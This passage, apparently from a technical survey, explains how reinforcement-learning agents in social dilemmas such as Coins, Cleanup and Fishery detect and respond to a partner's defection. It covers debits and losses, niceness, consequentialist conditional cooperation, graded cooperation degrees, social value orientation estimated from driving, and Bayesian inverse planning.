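CleanUp-Lite is a harder test. Two players share a small grid with an orchard at one side and a river near the other. Picking an apple earns 1 point, but fewer apples grow as dirt builds up in the river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. A player can also zap its partner, putting the partner out of action for five rounds. A player can defect by neglecting the river or by zapping its partner, and either can hurt the defector too by leaving fewer apples to pick.

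Two PPO agents had a combined score of 14. The combined score was 16 when a PPO agent played with an RQA agent that switched between policies, and 18 when it played with an RQA agent that always cooperated. With only five runs per pairing and standard deviations of up to 5, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that detecting and punishing defection helped. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for the agent that always cooperated. The switching agent's partner did clean somewhat more, but a partner can't clean right after being zapped.

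Morri and colleagues conclude that switching helps less when the main difficulty is coordination. The detector may also be poorly suited to this game. Neglecting the river for one step harms the other player very little, and the harm comes later, so $\delta$ has to pick up many small differences in long-term value. The players may also do best when one cleans while the other picks apples. If the agent has learned to clean, its own policy is then a misleading guide to what a cooperative partner should do.

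### How the agent's loss compares with the partner's gain

If the cooperative reference policy maximises the sum of rewards, a partner can't gain more from a single departure than the agent loses. Let $Q_1^{CC}$ be the agent's Q-value if both players cooperate from the next step onwards. The agent's loss from action $a_2$ is then

$$L(s,a_2)=Q_1^{CC}(s,a_2^C)-Q_1^{CC}(s,a_2).$$

Subtracting this from the debit $D(s,a_2)$, which is the partner's gain, and collecting the terms for each action gives

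$$D-L=\left[Q_1^{CC}(s,a_2)+Q_2^{CC}(s,a_2)\right]-\left[Q_1^{CC}(s,a_2^C)+Q_2^{CC}(s,a_2^C)\right]\le 0.$$

The first bracket is the joint total after the departure, and the second is the joint total after the cooperative action. The reference policies achieve the highest joint total available from state $s$, so the first bracket can't exceed the second, and $D\le L$. The difference between the brackets is the joint reward lost through the departure. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe defection in the prisoner's dilemma as raising a player's payoff while lowering its partner's by more. The inequality extends this to any Markov game, except that the partner's loss may also equal the player's gain.

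An agent that adds up its losses will therefore reach a given threshold at least as soon as one that adds up debits. With a threshold of 3, Red would stop cooperating after Blue's second theft instead of its fourth, because Red loses 2 from each theft. So in principle, an agent that measures its losses can detect every selfish defection that it would detect using debits.

This depends on the reference policy. Suppose the policy has Blue leave a coin that Red can't reach, so that the players end up with equal scores. If Blue takes the coin, Blue gains 1 and Red loses nothing, so only the debit shows a departure from the policy. The inequality can also fail slightly when the agent's learned policies and Q-values are imperfect. In RQA, the inequality holds only approximately because the cooperative policy maximises an estimate of the sum.

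The two measures differ most when the partner's action harms both players:

| Partner's action | Partner's gain | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Steals a coin | 1 | 2 |
| Takes an equally good route | 0 | 0 |
| Pays 1 point to cost the agent 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Has an accident that costs it 1 point and the agent 5 | −1 | 5 |

The third row shows spite. After ten such acts, the agent has lost 50 points, but the partner's running total of debits is −10. An agent that measures its own loss detects spite at the first act.

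However, it also flags the accident in the last row, which isn't the partner's fault. The numbers are identical, so no threshold could separate the two. The same problem arises with slow or incompetent partners. Red loses a little reward each time Blue is slow to collect a blue coin, so a clumsy cooperator can gradually build up the same record as a thief.

The debit suits an agent that only wants to deter selfish partners, since they gain nothing from spite or accidents. The loss is more useful to an agent that wants to protect itself. A partner that repeatedly makes the agent lose 5 points is worth avoiding, even if the partner means no harm.

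Even after measuring the loss, the agent doesn't know how severely to punish. The inequality helps a little, because a punishment that lowers the partner's rewards by more than $L$ must also lower them by more than the partner gained. But the agent can't see how much the punishment lowers those rewards either. Morri and colleagues set the length of the punishment by hand.

### What should the loss be compared with?

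RQA compares the partner's action with what a cooperator would have done. Eccles and colleagues instead compare it with what the partner usually does. Their agent learns to predict its own future reward from the partner's state, and again from the partner's state and action together. The difference is the *niceness* of the action:

$$n(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Niceness has the same form as an advantage, but it uses the partner's action and the agent's reward. A positive value means the agent can expect more reward than it could before the partner acted. To score a series of actions, the agent adds up their niceness, giving older actions less weight.

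Suppose Blue is next to a red coin and takes such coins 90% of the time. Counting only the immediate loss of 2 points, Red expects to lose 1.8 before Blue acts. Taking the coin then has a niceness of −0.2, and leaving it has a niceness of 1.8. If Blue takes such coins only 10% of the time, taking one has a niceness of −1.8. Blue's average niceness is zero in both cases because the measure compares each action with Blue's usual behavior, so a consistent thief and a consistent cooperator would get the same average score.

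This doesn't matter for Eccles and colleagues' purpose, because their agent earns an extra reward for matching its partner's niceness and doesn't classify the partner. It scores both players with the same network. If the partner steals and the agent doesn't, the agent scores higher and has a reason to become less generous. This works only if the game is symmetric, so in Coins they made it symmetric by swapping the colours in the partner's view of the board. The agent also has to see the partner's states and actions.

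The trained network gave an average niceness of −0.35 to taking the wrong coin, and almost exactly zero to taking the right coin or none. The penalty for a theft was smaller than the 2 points the agent loses, probably because the scores for earlier steps already included much of the expected loss. In one game, for example, the network gave negative scores to steps towards the agent's coin. The debit for such a step is zero, because debit is calculated as if the partner will cooperate from then on. Niceness is calculated as if the partner will go on behaving as it usually does, so it can turn negative before a theft, but it can also be negative for a harmless step.

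Eccles and colleagues also tested the method in two larger five-player games, each with one selfish learner and four agents that matched its niceness. In Cleanup, a game with the same conflict between picking apples and cleaning a river, these groups earned far more than groups of selfish agents and nearly as much as groups that matched a hand-made measure, the amount of waste each player removed. When several copies of the trained selfish learner continued learning without the matching agents, they soon cleaned less, so the matching agents' responses to niceness had been helping to sustain cooperation.

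*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's own prediction of the partner's behaviour as the baseline. The agent subtracts the value it expected from the value it got, divides by the range of possible values, and gives the partner that share of its reward, or nothing if the result is negative. If Blue leaves a coin that Red was certain it would steal, Blue gets the largest possible gift, but if Red was certain that Blue would leave the coin, Blue gets nothing. Because the gift depends on how much better the partner behaves than predicted, a partner that cooperates reliably receives less and less as the agent's predictions improve.

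*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes a "Reciprocator" agent that makes a similar comparison but keeps a running balance of how much the partner's actions have raised or lowered its own expected reward relative to a baseline. The agent earns extra reward for helping the partner when the balance is positive and for harming it when the balance is negative.

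An agent can also detect defection without a reference policy. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose the partner actions that would give the agent the least reward, while keeping its choices as varied as possible. If the agent would receive reward $r(a)$ after partner action $a$, the best solution gives that action a probability proportional to $e^{-r(a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight given to variety. The agent classes an action as defection if this probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.

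Whether an action counts as defection therefore depends on what else the partner could have done. When the partner is next to the agent's coin, taking it stands out as defection. But if the partner can only choose between giving the agent 3 points and giving it 5, giving 3 counts as defection, even if a cooperator would also give 3 because giving 5 would lose it many points.

The method nevertheless worked well in four games where agents could pay to fine each other. In Coins, two agents using it earned a combined 24.6 points, and when Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, the total fell to 0.01. The results were similar in the other three games, so the fines had to fall on the right actions to have much effect. The network used the agent's own reward to learn which actions to punish, but the researchers used their knowledge of the game to set the size of the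 fine. In Coins it was 1.1 points, slightly more than an agent earns by taking its partner's coin.

### Judging by results alone

All of these methods require the agent to see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed *consequentialist conditional cooperation* (CCC) for games where the agent can't. A CCC agent adds up the rewards it has received so far. It cooperates while the total is above a threshold and plays selfishly otherwise.

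The threshold rises or falls as the game goes on. The agent simulates many games in which both players cooperate, and many in which it cooperates and its partner defects. At time $t$ the threshold is

$$T_t=(1-\alpha)\,R_t^{CC}+\alpha\,R_t^{CD},$$

where $R_t^{CC}$ is a low percentile of the agent's total so far in the cooperative games and $R_t^{CD}$ is its average total in the games with a defector. In one example, Peysakhovich and Lerer used the 10th percentile and set $\alpha$ to 0.05. If these two totals were 40 and −20, the threshold would be 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 20 = 37. A lower percentile or a larger $\alpha$ makes the agent more lenient.

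During play, the agent needs to know only its own rewards. But Peysakhovich and Lerer train the cooperative policies on the sum of both players' rewards, so training still requires knowing the partner's rewards. RQA requires less knowledge of them.

The test game, Fishery, has two players on opposite sides of a lake, each unable to see the other. Young fish appear on both sides and swim across, maturing on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a cooperative player catches only mature fish and lets the young ones swim to its partner. If a player catches a young fish that its partner would have caught later, the player gains 1 point and the partner loses 3. The partner doesn't see this happen and only notices that fewer mature fish arrive, which could also happen because few fish appeared on the other side.

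CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators in Fishery and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in the long run, a CCC agent and a partner that always cooperates both earn the full rewards of cooperation. A partner that keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold earns no more than it would if both players were selfish.

The proof requires that the starting position has no effect on long-run average rewards, which rules out games where an early mistake does permanent damage. CCC also gives no general protection against a partner that tries to destroy value, even at its own expense. It can detect spite, because spite lowers the agent's total reward, but switching to selfish play may not stop it.

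A partner that has caused the agent's total to fall can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". The extra reward lifts the agent's total back above the threshold, so the agent doesn't need to recognise the apology.

Judging a partner by results is less reliable because luck affects them. Peysakhovich and Lerer showed this with a risky version of the Pong Player's Dilemma. When one player scores, the other loses 20 points with a probability of 10% and otherwise loses nothing, instead of always losing 2 points. The average loss per goal is the same, but most goals now cause no loss.

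They compared CCC with amTFT in this game and in the ordinary one. The first column of figures is an agent's score against a copy of itself. The second is how much worse it does against a defector than another defector would. The third is how much more its partner earns by cooperating than by defecting, so a negative number means the partner earns more by defecting.

| Game and strategy | Score against itself | Result against a defector | Partner's benefit from cooperating |
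|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong, CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary Pong, amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong, amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

CCC did at least as well as amTFT in ordinary Pong and used much less computation, but defectors exploited it in the risky game. A selfish player scores about 12 times in a game against one that always cooperates, and the chance that none of 12 goals carries a penalty is 0.9¹², or about 28%. In more than a quarter of such games, the victim would be unable to tell from its rewards that anything was wrong.

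amTFT still protected the agent because the debit depends on expected rewards, and a goal has the same expected effects in both games. But two amTFT agents lost 3.6 points each in the risky game, while two CCC agents lost only 0.2 each, which suggests that amTFT raised more false alarms.

CCC and RQA differ in whose rewards they measure and in whether they use actual or expected rewards. The second difference explains why CCC fails in this game, so the failure doesn't mean that an agent has to know its partner's rewards. If an agent used expected rewards, as RQA does, to measure its own loss, it would count a loss of about 2 points for each goal whether or not the penalty came up. But it would have to see the partner's actions and estimate their consequences accurately, which CCC was designed to avoid.

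### Other ways to learn the partner's rewards

Detection is much easier if the players agree to share information. In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) assume that every player sees all actions and rewards, and that the game is symmetric and restarts many times. The players learn the game as they play, so they sometimes have to try random actions. They share the random seed that determines when to experiment, so nobody mistakes an experiment for defection. Any other departure from the agreed policy triggers retaliation.

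Because the players know each other's rewards, they can also calculate how long the retaliation must last. If a player's value per game is $V^d$ when it defects on cooperators, $V^c$ when everyone cooperates and $V^r$ when the others retaliate, the number of games needed is

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{V^d-V^c}{V^c-V^r}\right\rceil.$$

With Axelrod's payoffs, the punishment needs to last (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1 game. A player who discounts future rewards needs a longer punishment, but the players here care about their average reward over many games. In practice, Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more game of retaliation made the method significantly more robust.

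In matrix games and small grid games, neither of the two selfish learning algorithms tested against the cooperative method ever scored higher than a player that used the method itself. But the paper acknowledges that players who couldn't communicate would have to work out whether a departure was an experiment or selfishness. The agents avoid this problem because they share a seed.

If an agent can't see its partner's rewards, it can try to estimate them. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trains an agent to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what happens next. The agent then applies the same model to what its partner observes and does. If both players have the same reward function, the model's output estimates the partner's reward. Otherwise, it estimates what the agent would have received in the partner's place.

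Mohamed and colleagues use these estimates to make agents care about each other, not to detect defection. In two of their three games, their best agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In the third, where players must leave enough apples for the supply to recover, agents that saw the true rewards earned more in total.

An agent could use the same estimates to calculate a debit, but it would need to have experienced the rewards in question. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent that only cleans may stop seeing the rewards for apples, so they replay its past rewards during training. An agent that never steals would similarly struggle to estimate what a thief gains.

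If Red estimated rewards in this way, Blue could not hide its thefts by claiming that red coins are worth nothing to it, because Red would ignore the claim and value the coins as it values its own. But Red would make the same estimate if the claim were true, so it would record a gain for Blue each time Blue walked over a coin it didn't want.

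## Can cooperation be measured by degree?

An agent that judges only whether its partner is a cooperator can respond in only two ways, which Eccles and colleagues listed among the limits of amTFT. If it could estimate the partner's *cooperation degree*, a number between 0 (full defection) and 1 (full cooperation), it could respond to slight selfishness by being slightly selfish itself. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate this degree by watching the game. During play the network needs only images of the board, so the agent doesn't have to see its partner's rewards or be told its partner's actions.

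Psychologists use a different graded measure, *social value orientation*, which is the weight a person puts on someone else's reward compared with their own. Self-driving car researchers estimate it from how people drive.

### Building a scale from two policies

Wang and colleagues first train a cooperative and a defecting policy by changing how much each player's reward counts. In the simplest version, player $i$ learns to maximise

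$$r_i' = r_i + a\,r_j,$$

where $a$ is the weight on the other player's reward. With $a=0$ the player learns to be selfish, and with $a=1$ it learns to maximise the sum.

They used two games, Apple-Pear and Fruit Gathering. In Apple-Pear, one player prefers apples and the other prefers pears. A player gets 1 point for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other kind, and loses 0.01 for each move. Taking the partner's fruit therefore gains a player 0.5 points and deprives the partner of 1, the same ratio as a theft in Coins. Fruit Gathering is a version of the apple-collecting game Gathering, in which two hits from a beam remove a player for 20 frames.

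In Apple-Pear, a single learner controlled both players and maximised a weighted sum of their rewards. Equal weights produced the cooperative policies, and weights of 0.75 on the defector's own reward and 0.25 on the other player's produced the defecting policies. Wang and colleagues avoided weights of 0 and 1 because a player whose reward has zero weight learns to stay away from the fruit, and its partner then learns poorly too. In Fruit Gathering, the players learned separately, with $a=0$ for defection and $a=0.5$ for cooperation.

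Training a new policy for every degree in between would take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues mix the two they have:

$$\pi^{w}=w\,\pi^C+(1-w)\,\pi^D.$$

The weight $w$ on the cooperative policy is the mixture's cooperation degree. If the cooperative policy steps towards the partner's fruit 10% of the time in some state and the defecting policy does so 90% of the time, a mixture with $w=0.75$ does so 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30% of the time.

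To check that the mixtures form a scale, they made 11 for each player, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and played them against each other. Joint rewards rose when both players became more cooperative, and a player earned more by becoming less cooperative while its partner stayed the same. *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), a workshop version of the work, gives joint totals from 1.49 to 1.74 in Apple-Pear and from 151 to 157 in Fruit Gathering. A single player's reward in Fruit Gathering ranged much more widely, from about 36 to 118. Cooperation in that game therefore mostly changes who gets the apples, since it raises the number collected by less than 4%.

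### Reading the degree from play

The detector takes a sequence of images and outputs a single number. A few convolutional layers pick out visual patterns in each image, and a recurrent network combines the results in order. The detector also learns to reconstruct the images, which helps it find useful features.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector only on the two extremes, labelling games 1 if they used the cooperative policy and 0 if they used the defecting policy. They then tested it on all 11 mixtures. In both games, the average reading rose almost in a straight line with the true degree of cooperation.

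The detector needed much longer sequences in Fruit Gathering (40 to 70 states) than in Apple-Pear (3 to 8 states). In Apple-Pear, a few steps can show which fruit a player is heading for, but the main sign of defection in Fruit Gathering is how often a player fires, and estimating a frequency takes longer.

The straight line is surprising because the detector was trained to distinguish between two policies, not to measure degrees of cooperation. Suppose a cooperator fires at 1% of steps, a defector fires at 20%, and the detector is given 50 steps. By Bayes' rule with even prior odds, three shots imply a 74% chance that the player is the cooperator, and four shots imply 10%. A perfect detector's output would therefore change sharply with a single shot, and a partner in the middle of the scale would get some high readings and some low ones. Only the average over many sequences could be close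 to the partner's true degree of cooperation, and nothing in the training makes that average follow a straight line.

The readings also depend on how errors are weighted in training. In Apple-Pear, Wang and colleagues made errors on defectors count twice as much as errors on cooperators. A detector that minimises this penalty will output 1/3 instead of 1/2 for a sequence equally likely to come from a cooperator or a defector. To deal with such distortions, they fit a line to the readings and use it to convert each one into a degree of cooperation.

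### Why 0.6 is not twice 0.3

Wang and colleagues say that the scale is only *ordinal*, so a policy of degree 0.6 is more cooperative than one of degree 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. One reason is that mixing two policies at every step doesn't mix their results in the same proportion.

Suppose Blue stands next to a red coin in Coins for three steps. The defecting policy would take the coin at once, while the cooperative policy would never take it. A mixture of degree $w$ leaves the coin alone with probability $w^3$, so a partner of degree 0.5 steals it 87.5% of the time and one of degree 0.9 steals it 27% of the time. If the theft instead required four selfish steps in a row, the partner of degree 0.5 would succeed only 6% of the time. The number of thefts would be proportional to $1-w$ if the partner chose one of the two policies at random for the whole game and Red didn't react.

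The ends of the scale are also arbitrary. A degree of 1 in Apple-Pear means the policy was trained to value both players' rewards equally, but in Fruit Gathering it means the policy was trained to value the partner's reward half as much as its own. An agent can therefore rank partners within one game, but it can't conclude that a partner with a degree of 0.7 in one game is more cooperative than one with 0.6 in another.

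### Why the reading depends on the agent

The agent's own behaviour affects how much evidence the detector gets about its partner. If the agent keeps knocking its partner out in Fruit Gathering, the partner spends much of the game off the board, where it can't fire at anyone. If the agent takes every fruit in Apple-Pear, its partner gets few chances to take the wrong fruit or leave it.

Wang and colleagues therefore fit a separate line for each of the agent's own 11 mixtures. During play, the agent uses the line for the mixture closest to its current policy. This is only approximate, because the agent adjusts its policy at every step and can follow several different policies within a sequence of 50 states.

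### Partners that aren't on the scale

The 11 test policies were all mixtures of the two policies in the training data. This is an easy test, because a cooperative test partner moves around the board exactly as the cooperative training partner did. A cooperator from a different training run might take different routes, and in Coins that difference was enough to make Grim treat cooperators as defectors. The results with mixtures don't show whether the detector would make the same mistake.

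In the workshop version, Wang and colleagues argue that the detector will also give sensible degrees to policies that aren't mixtures, because it learns key patterns such as frequent firing, but they report no test of this. Even if they are right about firing, some partners don't belong on the scale. For example, neither a spiteful player that gives up apples to keep firing nor a player that mostly stands still falls between the cooperative and defecting policies. The detector will still output a number for each, and the agent can't tell from that number that the partner is unfamiliar.

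Training with more varied partners is an obvious remedy. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a mix of other learners and simple fixed strategies. They learned to identify and adapt to each partner during play, and they cooperated with each other. According to the paper, agents have no incentive to learn this general skill without a diverse pool of partners. But each move in that game is already labelled as cooperation or defection, so the agents had an easier task than a detector that has to interpret movement on a board.

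Another option is to grade single actions, which requires no cooperative or defecting policies. Tang and colleagues train a network to learn which partner actions would hurt the agent most. They score an action by dividing the probability the network gives it by the probability of the most harmful action. Actions with probabilities at or below chance level score 0. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, contributing nothing scored 1, two partial contributions scored 0.79 and 0.70, and a full contribution scored 0. These scores rank the actions correctly, but the gaps between them partly depend on the setting that controls how much variety the network keeps in its choices. Tang and colleagues tested the method only in fairly simple games.

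### Responding to the estimate

One reading can be wrong, so the agent combines it with earlier ones by *exponential smoothing*:

$$\hat c_t=(1-\alpha)\,\hat c_{t-1}+\alpha\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the latest reading and $\hat c_t$ is the running estimate. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02 in Fruit Gathering, so each new reading moves the estimate 2% of the way towards itself. In Apple-Pear they set it to 1, which means no smoothing.

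If the readings were independent, $\alpha=0.02$ would reduce the random error to about a tenth of its original size. In practice it helps less, because each reading uses the last 50 states, so consecutive readings share 49 of them.

The agent then plays a mixture slightly more cooperative than its estimate of the partner. This small bonus lets two agents escape mutual defection. With a bonus of 0.05, perfect readings and no smoothing, two agents that start at 0 move to 0.05, then 0.10, and reach full cooperation after 20 updates. Without a bonus they would stay at 0. Against a partner that always defects, the agent stays at 0.05 and loses little. The bonus must be larger than the detector's average underestimate. If the readings were 0.1 too low on average, two fully cooperative agents with this bonus would slide back to defection.

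Wang and colleagues tried all four starting conditions (both agents cooperative, both defecting, and one of each in either order), and the agents always reached full cooperation. This happened within a few episodes in Apple-Pear but took longer in Fruit Gathering. Cooperation came quickly in Apple-Pear partly because agents often mistook defectors for cooperators and responded by cooperating more. They made this mistake because a player close to its preferred fruit will take it whether it is cooperative or selfish. The same mistake would help a partner that intends to keep defecting.

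They also tested the agent with a partner that switched between full cooperation and full defection on a fixed schedule. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two together earned more than if the agent had always defected. These comparisons show that the agent followed its partner's changes, but not that doing so was profitable, because always defecting earns the most against a partner that doesn't react.

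The agent became less accurate when the partner switched more often, because it needs time to detect each change. Smoothing causes part of the delay. Even if every reading were correct immediately after a switch from cooperation to defection, an estimate with $\alpha=0.02$ would take 35 steps to fall from 1 to below 0.5 and 114 steps to fall below 0.1. The readings also lag, because for the first 50 steps the detector's input still includes some states from before the switch.

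### Social value orientation

Cooperation degree describes behaviour, while social value orientation (SVO) describes a preference. If a person's own reward is $r_{\text{self}}$ and the other person's is $r_{\text{other}}$, the person is assumed to maximise

$$u=\cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{self}}+\sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{other}},$$

where the angle $\varphi$ is the SVO. Someone at 0° cares only about their own reward, someone at 45° values both equally, and someone at 90° cares only about the other person's. At −45°, a competitive person tries to get ahead of the other.

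Psychologists usually measure the angle with choices about money or points. In the test that *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes, a person makes six choices, each between nine ways of dividing a reward. If the average amounts chosen are $\bar c_{\text{self}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{other}}$, the angle is

$$\varphi=\arctan\frac{\bar c_{\text{other}}-50}{\bar c_{\text{self}}-50}.$$

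Someone who keeps 85 on average and gives 70 has an angle of about 30°. The test classifies people above 57.15° as altruists, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as cooperative, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualists, and those below −12.04° as competitive.

The weights that Wang and colleagues used in training can also be written as angles, since maximising $r_i+a\,r_j$ is the same as having an SVO with $\tan\varphi=a$. In Apple-Pear, their cooperative policies correspond to 45° and their defecting policies to about 18°. In Fruit Gathering, the angles are about 27° and 0°. Unlike cooperation degrees, these angles have the same meaning in both games. But they describe preferences, which don't determine behaviour by themselves. For example, two selfish players may cooperate if both benefit.

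### Inferring the angle from driving

People on the road don't fill in questionnaires, so Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, inferred their SVO from how they moved. They treat an encounter such as a motorway merge as a game in which drivers are rewarded for things like progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance. The method works as follows:

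1. It learns the reward functions from recordings of human driving, by looking for rewards that would make the recorded behaviour sensible.
2. For each candidate angle, it predicts the path the driver would take. It does this by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of paths in which no driver could do better by changing only their own.
3. It compares each predicted path with the real one. The closer they are, the more likely the angle.
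4. It repeats the comparison as the cars move, and uses the latest estimate to predict what the driver will do next.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline model assumed that other cars simply stay in their lanes:

| Model of the other drivers | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Stay in lane and don't react | 1.000 |
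| React, but care only about themselves | 0.947 |
| React, with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| React, with an angle estimated continuously | 0.753 |

Most of the improvement came from the angle rather than from treating the encounter as a game. A 25% reduction in squared error means the predictions were typically about 13% closer to the real positions.

The estimates also showed that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of. The difference probably comes more from merging than from the people, since the same person merges one day and not the next. In one recorded merge, the driver already in the lane looked selfish after two seconds, more prosocial after five, while dropping back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car was in. A person's values don't change that fast, so the angle that best fits a few seconds of driving must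 also reflect the driver's situation, and perhaps when the driver noticed the other car.

### When behaviour reveals the angle

In a simulated merge where the true angle was 80°, the estimate was poor at first, quickly became accurate once the cars had to deal with each other, and drifted away from the true value after the merge. Schwarting and colleagues conclude that the angle can be estimated only while the drivers' actions matter to each other. This is because, if nothing a driver does affects $r_{\text{other}}$, the second term in the formula is the same for every action, so drivers with very different angles all do the same thing. Similarly, Blue reveals nothing about its angle in Coins while no red coin is within reach.

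Even a relevant choice may reveal little. If only immediate rewards count, Blue gains $\cos\varphi-2\sin\varphi$ in utility by taking a red coin, which is positive if $\varphi$ is below about 27°. If Blue always chooses the better option, one theft shows that its angle is below about 27°, and further thefts add no information. To narrow the range, Red would need to see choices with different stakes, which are common in driving but don't arise in Coins.

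Methods like this one usually assume that people choose better options more often but not always. In Schwarting and colleagues' model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^u$. A partner at 0° would then take a red coin 73% of the time, and one at 45° would take it 33% of the time. The angle can therefore be estimated from how often the partner takes red coins, but the estimate depends on how consistent the model assumes people to be. If every reward were five times as large, which makes choices more consistent, a rate of 33% would imply an angle of 30° instead of 45°. A partner that often chooses worse options by mistake can therefore seem more or less caring than it is.

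### Newer estimates from driving

Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, replace the single best angle with a probability distribution, which they update by Bayes' rule as each new stretch of driving comes in. The spread of the distribution shows how uncertain the estimate is. Their system samples several angles from it and predicts a path for each, so uncertainty about the driver carries over into the predictions. They compared this with fixing the angle in advance, using recordings from US and German motorways:

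| Angle used | Average error, US data (m) | Average error, German data (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0° | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Fixed at 45° | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Fixed at 90° | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Updated continuously | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Updating the angle improved prediction, but it's less clear that the angle measures how much a driver cares about others, so it may not be a sound basis for deciding whether the driver is cooperating. The paper limits the angle to between 0° and 90° in one place and allows a full circle in another. In its worked example, a car that keeps driving slowly while another merges gets an estimate near 135°, which the paper interprets as strong altruism. But under the formula, a driver at 135° wants to reduce their own reward. The car had also been slow before the merge began, so it may just have been in slow traffic.

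Competitive driving may be a way to cooperate. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) estimated a similar preference from recordings of left turns across oncoming traffic, and found that drivers sometimes act competitively to coordinate. A driver who speeds up makes it clear who will go first, which can save both drivers time.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, found a related pattern when they added the two players' angles together at each moment. They had 96 people play 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross first. A player earns 50 points for crossing first and loses points for changing speed, and a collision carries a large penalty for both. In the most successful rounds, the sum of the angles quickly settled near 90°, typically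 with one player claiming priority and the other giving way. The sum stayed below 90° in rounds that ended in a collision, and a sum above 90° meant both players were holding back.

In such a game, a player at 0° who goes first may be doing what the pair needs, and two players at 90° would both wait. An agent that treated a low angle as defection would punish partners for taking their turn. Yang and colleagues gave language models this principle and two others, on making the outcome predictable and on recognising who has the advantage. Small models trained to reproduce the resulting behaviour scored 43% more with human partners than pairs of people did, though the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the angles.

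## How does Bayesian inference over partner types work?

The driving studies estimate a single number for how much a driver cares about others by finding the value that best predicts the driver's path. The same reasoning works for any list of hypotheses about a partner. An agent predicts how each *partner type* (cooperative, selfish or spiteful, for example) would act in the current situation, then raises the probability of the types whose predicted behavior best matches what the partner did. This gives the agent a probability that the partner is cooperating, whereas earlier methods kept a running total of gains or losses.

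### Inferring goals from movement

Psychologists developed this method to explain how people understand each other's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people expect others to pursue their goals fairly efficiently. Planning starts from a goal and finds actions that would achieve it. *Inverse planning* starts from the actions and finds goals that would make them sensible, using Bayes' rule:

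$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

The last term, the *prior*, is how likely the goal seemed before the agent did anything. The term before it, the *likelihood*, comes from a planner. For each goal, the planner calculates the Q-value of every action and turns these values into probabilities:

$$P(a\mid s,\text{goal})\propto e^{\beta Q_{\text{goal}}(s,a)}.$$

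The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent picks the best action. At $\beta=0$ it acts at random, and at high values it almost never makes a mistake. Equally good actions always get equal probabilities, so a cooperator that takes an unexpected but equally good route doesn't look like a defector, whereas Grim classified it as one.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that gave a shortcut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people thought B was unlikely. When the wall had no gap, people who saw the same path rated B about as likely as goal A. The same movement can therefore support different conclusions about an agent's goal, depending on what else the agent could have done.

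The best version of the model correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. A much simpler rule, which takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96 because it matches the model on most paths. The simple rule failed when the latest step was ambiguous and only the earlier part of the path favoured one goal.

### Helping and hindering

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied inverse planning to goals that concern someone else. They describe a helper or hinderer $j$ as maximising

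$$R_j=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]-c(a_j),$$

where $R_i$ is the other agent's reward and $c(a_j)$ is the cost of $j$'s own action. The weight $\rho$ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. This definition doesn't mention any particular movement, so pushing someone towards their goal, clearing a path for them and stepping aside can all count as help.

Ullman and colleagues made 24 animations of a large and a small agent in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one, and in half the animations it could also push a boulder. Twenty adults watched each animation cut off at four different points and judged which of four goals the large agent had: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping the small agent or hindering it.

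Ullman and colleagues compared inverse planning with a statistical model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. Over all four goals the two did similarly well, with correlations with people's judgements of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. When the question was only whether the large agent was helping or hindering, the correlations were 0.73 for inverse planning and 0.44 for the cue model. The cue model also transferred badly. After the researchers fitted it to the animations without a boulder, its correlation on those with a boulder was only 0.42. These results are a good reason to use inverse planning instead of cues in a cooperative agent that will meet new games.

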